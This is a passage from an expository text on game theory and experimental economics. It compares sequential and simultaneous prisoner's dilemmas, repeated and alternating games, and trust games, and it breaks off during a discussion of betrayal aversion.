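In a longer sequence, a first mover can hope to influence several people. Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón showed in 2019 that this hope can, in theory, make even selfish players cooperate if they do not know their position. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the argument with 85 participants in Lancaster, mostly undergraduates. Players in groups of five chose one after another, and each player's choice was matched with the choice of each of the other four, with payoffs T, R, P and S of 600, 500, 100 and 50 tokens. Players saw the choices of the two people just before them, so anyone who saw two choices could be third, fourth or fifth.

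Suppose everyone cooperates until they see a defection. A player who sees two cooperators and cooperates too gets 4 × 500, or 2,000 tokens. If she defects, everyone after her defects too, and she gets 1,400 if she is third, 1,900 if she is fourth and 2,400 if she is fifth. That averages 1,900, so she should cooperate if she doesn't know her position. If she knew she was last, she would defect, and cooperation would break down.

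The participants did not behave this way. Those who didn't know their position cooperated 41 per cent of the time after seeing two defections, 37 per cent after seeing one and 38 per cent after seeing none. (One table in the paper gives 44 for the last figure, but the overall rates imply 38.) These differences are not significant. Anwar and colleagues estimate from the individual choices that 28 per cent of participants followed Gallice and Monzón's reasoning and 48 per cent were free-riders. The 28 per cent estimate is uncertain, because participants overall did not cooperate more when they saw more cooperation. In a similar experiment in 2018, Vyrastekova and Funaki also found much free-riding, and no difference between players who knew their position and players who did not.

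Players who moved first, and who knew their position, cooperated most often, 53 per cent of the time. They may have hoped to set an example, but second players cooperated 44 per cent of the time whether the first had cooperated or defected. Because followers cooperated about 40 per cent of the time either way, a first mover who cooperated gave up about 280 tokens on average, or a little over a pound.

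## Does the order of moves still matter when the game is repeated?

Nora and Omar are neighbours, so they may well want to swap bread for cheese again next week. If one of them cheats, the other can stop delivering, and the cheat loses all the later swaps. In theory, two selfish players need the same chance of meeting again to keep up such a bargain, whether they move in turn or at the same time. In experiments, however, people cooperate much more often when the second player can see the first player's move, provided cooperation could be worthwhile but would be risky to start.

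### How likely must another meeting be?

Suppose both neighbours follow a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on they always defect. Let δ be the discount factor, here the probability that there will be another week. A player in the simultaneous game who keeps cooperating gets R in every week that the game lasts, which adds up to R/(1 − δ) on average. A player who cheats gets T this week and P in every later week, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

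R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the bread and cheese game, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. When δ is one half, the neighbours expect one more week on average. A cheat gains 2 units now and loses 2 in each later week, so on average he exactly breaks even.

Suppose Nora now delivers in the evening and Omar responds the next morning, every week. Once Omar has found the bread, he can get R/(1 − δ) by giving his cheese or T + δP/(1 − δ) by keeping it. If Nora keeps her bread, Omar finds none and keeps his cheese that same morning, so she gets P at once and never gets T. Since R is higher than P, she has no reason to cheat a partner who follows grim trigger, however unlikely another week is. The bargain therefore depends entirely on Omar, who needs the same discount factor as a player in the simultaneous game.

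A milder strategy would not sustain cooperation at a lower δ, because grim trigger is the harshest punishment whether the players move simultaneously or sequentially. A player can always get at least P by defecting, so the other player cannot push their payoff below P.

A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both neighbours always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is an equilibrium too. For both orders of moves, the standard theory of repeated games therefore predicts that selfish players defect below the threshold and may cooperate or defect above it.

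### The risk of being the only one to cooperate

Two neighbours who choose simultaneously have to guess which of these equilibria the other has in mind. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette measured this strategic uncertainty in 2011 by supposing that each player chooses once, at the start, between always defecting and cooperating conditionally, as in grim trigger. The basin of attraction of always defecting is the highest probability of meeting a conditional cooperator at which defecting is still the best choice. If the basin is 0.8, cooperating is the better choice only when a player is more than 80 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate conditionally.

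A conditional cooperator who meets a defector loses P − S, once, and then defects as well. One who meets another conditional cooperator gains R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) compared with cheating. The basin is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which simplifies to

(P − S) / [R + P − T − S + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)].

In the bread and cheese game this is 1 when δ is 0.5, 0.5 when δ is 0.6 and 0.2 when δ is 0.75. So when δ is 0.5, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, Nora would cooperate only if she were certain that Omar would too.

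Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (the published version of *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*), worked out the basin for the sequential game. Omar, who moves second, can wait to see whether there is bread on his doorstep. If there is none, he keeps his cheese and loses nothing. If there is some, he does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, as long as δ is at or above the threshold. Conditional cooperation is then never worse for him than always defecting, whatever he thought Nora would do, and the basin is zero. Nora can work this out, so she cooperates too. The basin drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold, whereas in the simultaneous game it shrinks gradually as δ rises.

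This argument assumes that both players want only money and know this about each other. A more doubtful Nora still needs less confidence than she would in the simultaneous game, because by defecting first she can only get P. If *q* is the probability that Omar will cooperate conditionally, she should cooperate when *q* is above

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/(1 − δ)].

When δ is zero, the trust threshold is one third, as in the one-shot game. When δ is one half, it is one fifth, while in the simultaneous game with the same δ the threshold is one, meaning certainty.

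### Six settings in Valencia

Ghidoni and Suetens tested these predictions with 540 participants at a laboratory in Valencia in 2017 and 2018. In every game T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. The researchers varied R (32, 40 or 48) and the probability of another round (0.5 or 0.75). In each of the six settings, 30 people played the simultaneous game and 60 the sequential one. Everyone played 50 repeated games. At the start of each game, the computer drew a partner from the player's group of ten and, in the sequential version, decided who moved first.

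In the setting where R is 40 and the probability of another round is 0.5, a game lasts two rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators can expect 40/(1 − 0.5), or 80 points each. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 50 in the first round and can expect 25 more later, for a total of 75. The conditional cooperator can expect 12 + 25, or 37, while two defectors can expect 50 each. Compared with defecting, cooperating earns 5 points more against a conditional cooperator and 13 fewer against a defector. In the simultaneous game, a player should cooperate only if the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator exceeds 13/18, or about 72 per cent.

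In the sequential game, a second mover who has seen the first mover cooperate gets 80 by cooperating and 75 by defecting, and so cooperates. A first mover who expects this gets 80 by cooperating and 50 by defecting, so she cooperates too. Even if she has doubts, cooperating is worthwhile for her if there is at least about a 30 per cent chance (13/43) that the second mover will cooperate conditionally.

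The table orders the six settings by their basin in the simultaneous game. The results are for the opening rounds of the last 20 games, when players had some experience.

| R | Probability of another round | Threshold for δ | Basin, simultaneous | Basin, sequential | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | Close to 0 in both games |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0 | About 40 points higher in the sequential game |
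| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 | About 40 points higher in the sequential game |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0 | About 40 points higher in the sequential game |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 | Slightly higher in the sequential game, not significant |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 | Close to 100 per cent in both games |

In the three intermediate settings, the gain was between 38 and 41 percentage points. Standard theory cannot explain this because it predicts no difference between the two orders. The basin of attraction predicts where the difference appears and explains why it is missing at the two extremes. At the lower extreme, neither order makes cooperation worthwhile, and at the upper extreme, the risk of cooperating is so small that players cooperate even when they move simultaneously.

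The basin does not fully explain the results. If it did, everybody would have cooperated in the sequential game in five of the settings, and the gain would have been largest where the simultaneous basin was largest. Instead, the gain was about the same for basins of 0.81 and 0.38, and cooperation in the sequential game rose with R and with the probability of another round. In the setting where cooperation could not be profitable, cooperation started well above zero and fell as people learned to defect. In the other five, cooperation in the sequential game grew over the 50 games, while in the simultaneous game it grew only in the two settings with the smallest basins.

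### What each role contributed

Second movers rarely cooperated after a defection in any setting. When the first mover cooperated, between 44 and 95 per cent of second movers did too, depending on the setting. In the three intermediate settings, first movers also cooperated more often than simultaneous players, so letting the second mover see the first move increased cooperation in both roles. First movers may have cooperated because they expected second movers to reciprocate, as the theory supposes.

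The 44 per cent comes from the setting where R was 32 and the probability 0.5, in which a selfish second mover should always defect. A few people were responsible for most of this cooperation. Of the 54 who met a cooperative first mover at least once, 18 returned cooperation more than half the time. When cooperation paid well, a few people were responsible for most of the defections, although defecting cost them money. If everyone were selfish and merely made mistakes, these deviations would have been spread more evenly. Ghidoni and Suetens conclude that some people have a taste for returning cooperation and a few have a taste for defecting.

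In the five settings where cooperating could be profitable, people who returned cooperation more often also offered it more often. The researchers suspect that this is largely because selfish players had a reason to cooperate whether they moved first or second. In the setting with no such reason, the link disappeared. There, 14 of the 18 players who usually returned cooperation offered it less often than would have earned them the most money, compared with 19 of the other 36. Fehr and Schmidt's model would predict this for people who dislike earning less than the other player, but the groups are too small for the difference to be conclusive.

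Few second movers had grounds to defect in the belief that the first mover would cooperate no matter what. A selfish player who believed this should defect whatever δ is, but Ghidoni and Suetens estimate that less than 2 per cent of first movers in the intermediate settings always cooperated.

The result may help explain why people cooperate so much in experiments that run in nearly continuous time, where they can change their choice at almost any moment. Such players see what their partner is doing before they respond, so in effect they move in sequence. They also interact more often and choose when to move, which makes it hard to tell how much the order of moves contributes to cooperation. In a 2017 experiment, Evan Calford and Ryan Oprea also raised cooperation by freezing players' choices for a few seconds, which removes strategic uncertainty.

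### A setting where selfish players should defect

If some people have a taste for cooperation, a visible first move might help even when δ is below the threshold. Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, built a model of this. Each player knows the strength of their own taste for cooperation but not that of their partner, and cooperates conditionally if the taste is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on the risk:

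- A second mover who has seen cooperation runs no risk, so even a fairly weak taste is enough.
- A first mover runs some risk, but knows that second movers cooperate readily, and so needs a stronger taste.
- A simultaneous player needs the strongest taste, because the partner is running a risk too and is therefore less likely to cooperate.

The model therefore predicts that second movers return cooperation most often, first movers offer it less often, and simultaneous players cooperate least. It also predicts more mutual cooperation in the sequential game. As in the one-shot game, average cooperation in the opening round of the sequential game can be higher or lower than in the simultaneous game.

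Kartal and Müller tested the model with 280 participants in Vienna, using the payoffs of the least promising setting above (R of 32 and a probability of 0.5). One group played simultaneously, one played in sequence and one played simultaneously after chatting freely before every round. First movers cooperated clearly more often than simultaneous players, and mutual cooperation was also more common. Ghidoni and Suetens put the gain in cooperation from moving in sequence at about 20 percentage points. The group that could chat cooperated the most by far. The model explains this too, provided that enough of those who intend to defect admit it, because conditional cooperators can then recognise each other before taking any risk.

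These results are hard to reconcile with those from Valencia, where the same payoffs and the same probability led to almost no cooperation in either order. The explanation may be that the first mover's decision was close. According to the formula for a doubtful first mover, cooperation is profitable in this setting if more than 48 per cent (13/27) of second movers return it. In the last 20 games in Valencia, 44 per cent did, and over the whole experiment first movers would have lost money by cooperating in four of the six groups of ten. Slightly more cooperative participants in Vienna could have made it profitable. Kartal and Müller found large differences between groups, and their model implies that results should vary with the participants. Their participants also kept the same role throughout, while those in Valencia switched roles.

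### What happens when people know the game is ending

In 1974, Stuart Oskamp compared sequential and simultaneous play in a repeated game. He told participants that they would play 60 rounds but stopped after 50, to keep them from changing their behaviour near the end. According to Ghidoni and Suetens, he found that the size of the payoffs affected cooperation less in the sequential game than in the simultaneous one. Because he announced a fixed number of rounds, selfish players reasoning backward from the last round should have defected throughout in both games.

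People usually cooperate in such games and then stop shortly before the end. The economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that selfish players may have good reason to do this. A selfish player who thinks his partner might be a reciprocator can gain by behaving like one until the last few rounds. But a genuine reciprocator may also stop near the end, because he expects his partner to. We therefore can't tell these two motives apart from people's choices alone.

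*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) separated the two kinds of cooperation with a variant of the strategy method. At Tilburg University, 180 people each played a single repeated game. In the main version, each player made two choices in every round, one to apply if it was the last round and one to apply if it was not. Second movers also chose a response to each possible first move. The players learned whether the game would continue only after they had chosen. A second mover who returned cooperation in a last round therefore could not have been hoping for a later reward.

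The payoffs T, R, P and S were 33, 22, 15 and 10, and the game continued with a probability of 0.6. The threshold is 11/18, or 0.61, so cooperation among purely selfish players just fails to be an equilibrium. Thirty pairs played this version, and their second movers' plans were distributed as follows:

| Second mover's plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
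| Return cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Most returned cooperation thus depended on the prospect of another round. First movers seem to have expected this, since their most common plan, chosen by 42 per cent, was to cooperate unless the round was the last. When the game was going to continue, 79 per cent of first movers cooperated with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 28 per cent with one who had defected. Second movers could therefore expect almost the same number of points from returning cooperation until the last round (48.0) as from always defecting (48.1).

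In the last round, 21 per cent of second movers were willing to return cooperation, less than in any of the one-shot experiments described earlier. This figure is only approximate because there were 30 second movers, and asking people about last rounds and other rounds side by side may have made the difference between them more obvious. The comparison still suggests that some people who return cooperation in one-shot games do so out of habits that suit repeated dealings. The method seems to have had little effect, since cooperation rates were similar in two control groups that chose in more ordinary ways.

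A later paper, *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018), showed by experiment that some people who return cooperation only while the game may continue aren't calculating what it will earn them, or at least not correctly. At Northwestern University in the United States, 142 students played one round and then, with a probability of one half, a second round with the same partner. T was 50, P was 25, S was 9, and R was 37 for some students and 30 for others.

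The researchers chose these payoffs so that a selfish second mover should always defect. The case for cooperating is strongest against a partner who cooperates at first and continues only if the second mover has returned cooperation. Against this partner, a second mover who cooperates in the first round and defects in the second expects 37 + ½ × 50, or 62 points, when R is 37. Defecting in both rounds yields an expected 50 + ½ × 25, or 62.5. When R is 30, cooperating first yields only 55. Against any other partner, cooperating first compares no better with defecting twice.

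Many students still returned cooperation in the first round after playing the game more than ten times. When R was 37, 19 per cent of experienced second movers returned cooperation in the first round only, and 14 per cent did so in both rounds. When R was 30, and returning cooperation meant giving up more, the first share was 6 per cent and the second was still 14 per cent. First movers cooperated in at most 9 per cent of the later games, so second movers seldom lost anything by this mistake, but Reuben and Suetens find that the small loss alone cannot explain how common it was to return cooperation only in the first round. They suggest that people may be applying a rule of thumb about building a reputation that they learned outside the laboratory.

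There is also evidence that concern for others supports cooperation in indefinitely repeated games. In *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi ran experiments with 1,074 people, some grouped with others who had similar social preferences and some placed in mixed groups. Groups of people who cared about others sustained high levels of cooperation. Self-interest and concern for others can therefore both sustain a repeated exchange, and a second mover's behaviour before the last round reveals little about which one motivates them.

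### Taking turns to do favours

In the alternating game, Nora and Omar take turns doing each other favours. Suppose each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. In the earlier notation, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1.

*Is the repeated prisoner's dilemma a good model of reciprocal altruism* compared the usual simultaneous model with models in which help occurs in sequence or in continuous time, and found that they share the same essential properties. But the order of moves seems to matter more when players have short memories, especially if they sometimes make mistakes.

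The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported that win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, did better in simulations of evolution. A Pavlov player repeats a move that has just earned a good payoff (T or R) and changes one that has earned a bad payoff (P or S), so it cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.

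Suppose two such players are cooperating in the simultaneous game when Nora defects by mistake. She gets T, so she defects again. Omar gets S, so he switches to defecting. In the next round both get P, so both switch, and they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's previous move.

Now suppose that they take turns. Nora withholds a favour by mistake. Omar's last move was to give, so the two moves differ and he refuses. Nora sees two refusals and gives. Omar's refusal was followed by a gift, so he "stays" with it and refuses again. The last two moves now differ, so Nora refuses too. Omar sees two refusals and gives, but Nora refuses because the last two moves differ again. This pattern of two refusals followed by one gift repeats until someone makes another mistake. The strategy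 works in the simultaneous game because both players switch back to cooperation at the same moment, which players who take turns can't do.

Two tit-for-tat players who take turns do not recover from a mistake by themselves either. After Nora's mistake, Omar copies her refusal, she copies his, and the favours stop until one of them gives by accident. *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (Sigmund and Nowak, 1994) found that strategies based only on the other player's last move earn the same overall payoff in the alternating and simultaneous games, even though the sequence of moves can differ.

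In their simulations, evolution in the alternating game tended towards generous tit-for-tat, which always returns a favour and sometimes does one even after a refusal. If the chance of forgiving is *g*, a partner who never gives gets 3*g* per turn on average, while one who always gives gets 3 − 1 = 2. So *g* can be as high as two thirds before never giving does better than always giving. At that level, Omar forgives Nora's mistake two times out of three, and if he doesn't, she forgives his refusal two times out of three, so the chance that both refuse is only one in nine.

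Marcus Frean, who also studied the alternating game in 1994, reported success for a strategy called firm-but-fair. It refuses only after giving to someone who then refused, so it gives even after both players have refused. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* later studied the same strategy under the name Forgiver. The main difference from win-stay, lose-shift is that a firm-but-fair player returns a favour received after refusing one, instead of continuing to exploit the giver.

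### Which strategies can last?

Both 1994 studies relied on simulations. Park and colleagues worked out mathematically which strategies can sustain cooperation in the alternating game if each player remembers only each side's last move. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of those moves.

Testing whether a strategy is an equilibrium would normally mean comparing it with infinitely many others. Park and colleagues showed that when players take turns, four are enough: always give, always refuse, copy the other's last move, or do the opposite. This is because a player facing a partner of this kind can do just as well by remembering only the partner's last move. That shortcut does not work in the simultaneous game.

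If nobody makes mistakes, the same strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, sustain full cooperation in both games. Win-stay, lose-shift and firm-but-fair do too, if the recipient of a favour gains at least twice what the giver loses. The simulations by Park and colleagues produced almost identical rates of cooperation in the two games.

The two games differ when players make mistakes. If mistakes are rare and a favour is worth more than twice its cost, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game, meaning that no rare newcomer can spread among players who use it. The factor of two arises because a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift receives a favour only every other round, and so earns half the value of a favour per round on average, while mutual cooperation earns the full value minus the cost.

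In the alternating game with mistakes, a strategy that sustains cooperation must always return a favour and must give with one exact probability after two refusals. If the player gave more often, a tit-for-tat partner would do better by waiting for the other to resume the favours. If the player gave less often, a partner who always gave would do better by resuming them. When favours are worth 3 and cost 1, and 2 per cent of moves are mistakes, the probability is about 0.65. The strategies that meet these conditions range from generous tit-for-tat to a version of firm-but-fair that gives at random after two refusals. None of them is evolutionarily stable. For instance, players who always give can spread by chance among them, and defectors can then exploit those players.

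Park and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who imitated successful strategies. With mistakes in 2 per cent of moves, cooperation was consistently lower in the alternating game than in the simultaneous one. The difference was clearest when favours were moderately valuable and mistakes moderately common. It almost disappeared when players remembered the last two moves of each side. When the game had a limited expected length, cooperation needed at least about ten rounds to evolve. It was also more likely when players took turns regularly than when chance decided who moved next.

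A repeated sequential game in which Nora always goes first has the same order of moves as an alternating game: Nora, Omar, Nora, Omar. If each favour changes the players' payoffs by fixed amounts, grouping the moves into rounds makes no difference. A visible first move raises cooperation by 40 points in Valencia but lowers it in these simulations, probably because the players face different problems. In Valencia, the games lasted two to four rounds on average, the computer carried out every choice correctly, and the hard part was starting to cooperate with a stranger. The simulated players meet for a long time and often carry out the wrong move, so their success depends on how quickly they recover.

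### Do people use these strategies?

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the predictions with people. According to the evolution textbook Frozen Evolution, the participants were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern, who played for money and did not know the theory. Cooperation dominated in both games. In each, about 30 per cent of the students behaved much like generous tit-for-tat players and 70 per cent like win-stay, lose-shift players.

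The students' earnings fitted the theory better than their choice of strategy did. Students who resembled win-stay, lose-shift players appeared to earn more in the simultaneous game, and those who resembled generous tit-for-tat players earned more in the alternating one. But students used the same kind of strategy in both games, so most used the less suitable strategy in the alternating game.

Win-stay, lose-shift may have hurt the students less than the simulations would suggest. Those who used it lost less to defectors, and took advantage of cooperators more readily, than they would have by following the simple rule. Frozen Evolution adds that the students drew on several previous rounds, not just the last. This fits Sigmund and Nowak's finding that win-stay, lose-shift can succeed in the alternating game only if players remember more of their past encounters.

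## In what sense is the sequential game a model of trust?

When Nora leaves her bread on Omar's doorstep with no guarantee of getting cheese, it seems natural to say that she trusts him. Researchers have described the game in terms of trust since the 1950s, at first with the simultaneous version in mind. The word fits her position, because she gains if Omar turns out to be reliable and loses if he doesn't, but it fits her choice less well. She may give because she expects him to repay her, which is what most people mean by trust, or for reasons that have little to do with what he will do.

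### From the prisoner's dilemma to the investment game

In *Trust and suspicion*, the psychologist Morton Deutsch (1958) used the prisoner's dilemma for what he believed was "the first attempt to investigate experimentally the phenomena of trust". Two players each won 9 units if both cooperated and lost 9 if both defected, while a lone defector won 10 and the partner lost 10. Deutsch told some participants to care about the partner's winnings as well as their own, some to care only about their own, and the rest to try to beat the partner. The first group cooperated much more than the others. In some sessions one player heard the other's choice before choosing, so this research included the sequential game from the start.

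Other researchers adopted this vocabulary. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), cited Deutsch in describing cooperation as a way of showing trust and defection as a way of showing suspicion. But a selfish player in the simultaneous game should defect even when she is sure her partner will cooperate. Deutsch's own results suggest that cooperation depended at least as much on what the players wanted as on what they expected.

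Later writers turned to situations in which one person has to rely on another. Partha Dasgupta's *Trust as a Commodity* (1988) treated a reputation for honesty as an asset that people invest in. Dishonest people may invest in it too, so a customer can see a seller behave honestly and still not know whether he is honest. David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) modelled the problem as a kind of one-sided prisoner's dilemma, in which only the second player, B, is tempted to cheat. Player A first chooses whether to trust B. If she doesn't, both get nothing. If she does, B can honour her trust, which gives each of them 10, or abuse it, which gives him 15 and her −5.

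Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe replaced the yes-or-no choice with an amount of money in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). Each player received 10 dollars. The first mover could send any part of it to an anonymous second mover. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the second mover could return any amount or nothing. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe called this the investment game, and it became the standard form of the trust game. A selfish second mover returns nothing, so a first mover who expects selfishness sends nothing. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reports that first movers in this experiment in fact sent just over half of their money on average, and that nearly half of the second movers returned more than the first mover had sent. The first movers still lost a little on average.

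### Coleman's rule

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman treated placing trust as a bet. One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without 200,000 pounds, and he needed the money within half an hour. The manager arranged the payment in a few minutes, with no contract and no paperwork except a telex to a Dutch bank.

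Let *p* be the chance that the other person proves trustworthy, *L* the loss if he doesn't and *G* the gain if he does. Coleman's rule is to place trust if

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*.

This is the trust threshold in another form. Compared with keeping her bread, Nora loses *L* = P − S if Omar cheats and gains *G* = R − P if he gives. Solving the rule for *p* gives *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*), which is *p* > (P − S)/(R − S). In the bread and cheese game, the threshold is odds of one to two, or a probability of one third. Kreps's payoffs also give a threshold of one third, while Deutsch's give one nineteenth. If his participants had moved first and cared only about their own winnings, they would have needed very little trust to cooperate.

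The bank's position was very different, because it had much to lose and little to gain. If the shipowner's gratitude and future business were worth 2,000 pounds to Hambros, the manager had to be more than 99 per cent sure of repayment. He told a journalist that he saw the decision as an equation with one unknown, whether it would work out, and that a merchant banker therefore depends on his information. Coleman adds that the gain is often harder to estimate than the loss. He gives the example of a farmer who baled a stranger's hay before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the petrol. The farmer knew what he was giving up that afternoon, but not what help he might need one day.

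Coleman's *Foundations of social theory* (1990) later included a chapter on trust. His rule assumes that a person who withholds trust keeps what she has and that nothing more happens.

### One branch fewer

That assumption holds in the trust game but not in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Omar can carry his cheese to Nora only in the basket she uses to deliver her bread. If she keeps her bread, he can't respond, so the game tree has three endings instead of four.

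| What happens | Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Nora gives, Omar gives | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Nora gives, Omar keeps | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Nora keeps, Omar keeps | 1, 1 | 1, 1 (Omar has no choice) |
| Nora keeps, Omar gives | 5, 0 | Cannot happen |

In the trust game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first player passes on everything or nothing, and the second returns two thirds or nothing. A second player who has received nothing has nothing to return, whereas Hume's second farmer could still help a neighbour who had refused to help him. The encyclopedia overlooks this difference when it calls the two games exactly the same.

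Bacharach and colleagues give three conditions for a trust game. The first mover must be worse off if she trusts and the second mover cheats than if she withholds trust, she must be better off if he doesn't cheat, and he must be tempted to cheat. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, these conditions are P > S, R > P and T > R, which together define the dilemma. Many writers also require the second mover to gain from being trusted. He does in the dilemma, since R > P, but Bacharach and colleagues point out that people also trust others who don't gain from it. For example, an escaping prisoner of war trusts a cottager to hide him, although the cottager would be safer if the prisoner had never come.

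The trust game's missing branch matters most for what an experimenter can learn about second movers. The Zurich students in Miettinen and colleagues' study included both reciprocators and people who always cooperated. In a trust game, both kinds would return what they owed, so the experimenter would count them all as trustworthy without knowing how many were reciprocating.

It can also change what the first mover should do. With those students as second movers in the bread and cheese game, Nora does better by keeping, because some of them would give her cheese anyway. In the trust game, giving is still worth 1.41 to her but keeping is worth exactly 1, so she should give, even though her opinion of Omar is the same. A first mover who defects in the sequential dilemma may therefore be hoping to exploit someone generous, but this can't be the reason for withholding trust, which never earns the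 first mover more than P.

In most experiments, so few second movers cooperate after the first mover defects that the sequential prisoner's dilemma and the trust game lead to nearly the same advice. Blanco and colleagues ended their game when the first mover defected, which makes it a trust game in the sense used here.

### Fear and greed in the simultaneous game

In the simultaneous game, each player's single choice reflects both how far they trust the partner and whether they are trustworthy. Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2005), in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, define an act of trust as one that voluntarily exposes a person to more good and more harm from what someone else does. By this definition, cooperating in a one-shot simultaneous dilemma is not an act of trust. Depending on what Omar does, Nora gets 3 or 0 if she gives and 5 or 1 if she keeps.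 His choice changes her payoff by 3 in the first case and by 4 in the second, so giving does not make her more dependent on him.

Fear and greed both lead players to defect. Someone who would like to cooperate but expects to be cheated defects to protect herself, and her partner sees only that she defected. He may conclude that she is greedy and defect in return, which confirms her fears. Yamagishi and colleagues cite Pruitt and Kimmel, who reviewed over a thousand studies in 1977, mostly of repeated games, and concluded that players failed to cooperate mainly because they did not trust their partners and only secondarily out of greed.

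In the sequential game, the second mover has no reason to fear being cheated, but the first mover's choice remains ambiguous. Even a first mover who defects may do so either because they expect to be cheated or because they want to end up ahead of their partner.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer compare the two situations directly in *Trust versus Rationality* (2025). In their trust game, the participant and her partner each got 5 dollars if she withheld trust. If she trusted and her partner honoured it, each got 10 dollars. If her partner did not honour it, the partner got 15 dollars and she got nothing. The simultaneous version had the same payoffs, including a safe 5 dollars for the participant, so it is not a strict prisoner's dilemma. Most students trusted in the trust game, 63 per cent in one study and 56 per cent in another, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the simultaneous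 version.

Greed can't explain the gap, since nobody could exploit a generous partner by taking the safe option. Beliefs explain only part of it. Students thought that between 44 and 49 per cent of partners would honour trust and that between 34 and 39 per cent would cooperate in the simultaneous version, all below the threshold of one half. When the researchers told them afterwards that the two games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. Other people who read the instructions compared the simultaneous game to poker or chess and the trust game to doing a favour or helping a friend. The layout may have contributed to these impressions, since the trust game appeared as a sequence of choices and the simultaneous game as a grid labelled "up", "down", "left" and "right".

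### Generosity without any hope of return

In *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (2004), James Cox proposed a way to separate trust from generosity. Some of his participants played the investment game. Others could send money, which the experimenters tripled, but the recipient could not send any back. This second group still sent 36 per cent of their money. People in the investment game sent a little under 60 per cent, so Cox attributed only the difference, about 24 percentage points, to trust. EconPort's *Trust Game*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, describes a simpler game for the same purpose. It calls the version in which the recipient cannot reply a "dictator control", because the first mover alone decides how much each player gets.

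Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, doubted that motives can simply be added together. They had 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston play both a trust game and a game in which the recipient could return nothing, so that they could compare each person's choices. The stakes were high, at 100 dollars or the local equivalent, but the researchers paid only a few people, chosen at random. On average, first movers sent 45 per cent of their money in the trust game, and participants sent 24 per cent in the other game. Subtracting the second figure from the first would attribute a little under half of the amount sent in the trust game to trust. But 24 first movers sent less in the trust game than in the other game, so subtraction would give them negative trust.

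The researchers then estimated how well other measures predicted the amount each first mover sent. Background, attitudes and willingness to gamble explained 15 per cent of the variation. Adding the amount people gave in the dictator version raised this to 31 per cent, adding the share they expected back instead raised it to 58 per cent, and adding both raised it to 62 per cent. Expectations therefore mattered most, although generosity had a separate effect. The researchers did not pay people for accurate forecasts, and some may have adjusted theirs to suit the amount they had just sent.

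First movers' expectations are hard to square with the view of trust as an investment. Of the 159 who sent anything, 36 per cent expected to get back more than they sent, 26 per cent expected to break even and 38 per cent expected a loss. Pessimism was roughly justified on average, since second movers returned 27 per cent of the tripled money, or 81 cents for each dollar sent. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that many people enjoy trusting and being kind. Dunning and colleagues dispute the role of kindness, citing two studies in which people who gave generously in dictator games did not trust more than others.

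### Betrayal and politeness

If trusting were just a bet, people should want the same odds from a stranger as from a lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this at Harvard. A first mover could choose a sure 10 dollars each for herself and her partner, or take a risk that gave them 15 each if it went well, but 8 to her and 22 to her partner if it went badly. A risk-neutral first mover would take the risk if the chance of the good outcome were above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

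Each first mover stated the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the risk. If the actual chance was at least that high, she took the risk, and otherwise she got the sure amount. She therefore had no reason to misstate this threshold. In the trust game, the actual chance was the share of second movers who had chosen the good outcome, and in the other two versions the experimenters drew a marble from an urn. The average thresholds were as follows.

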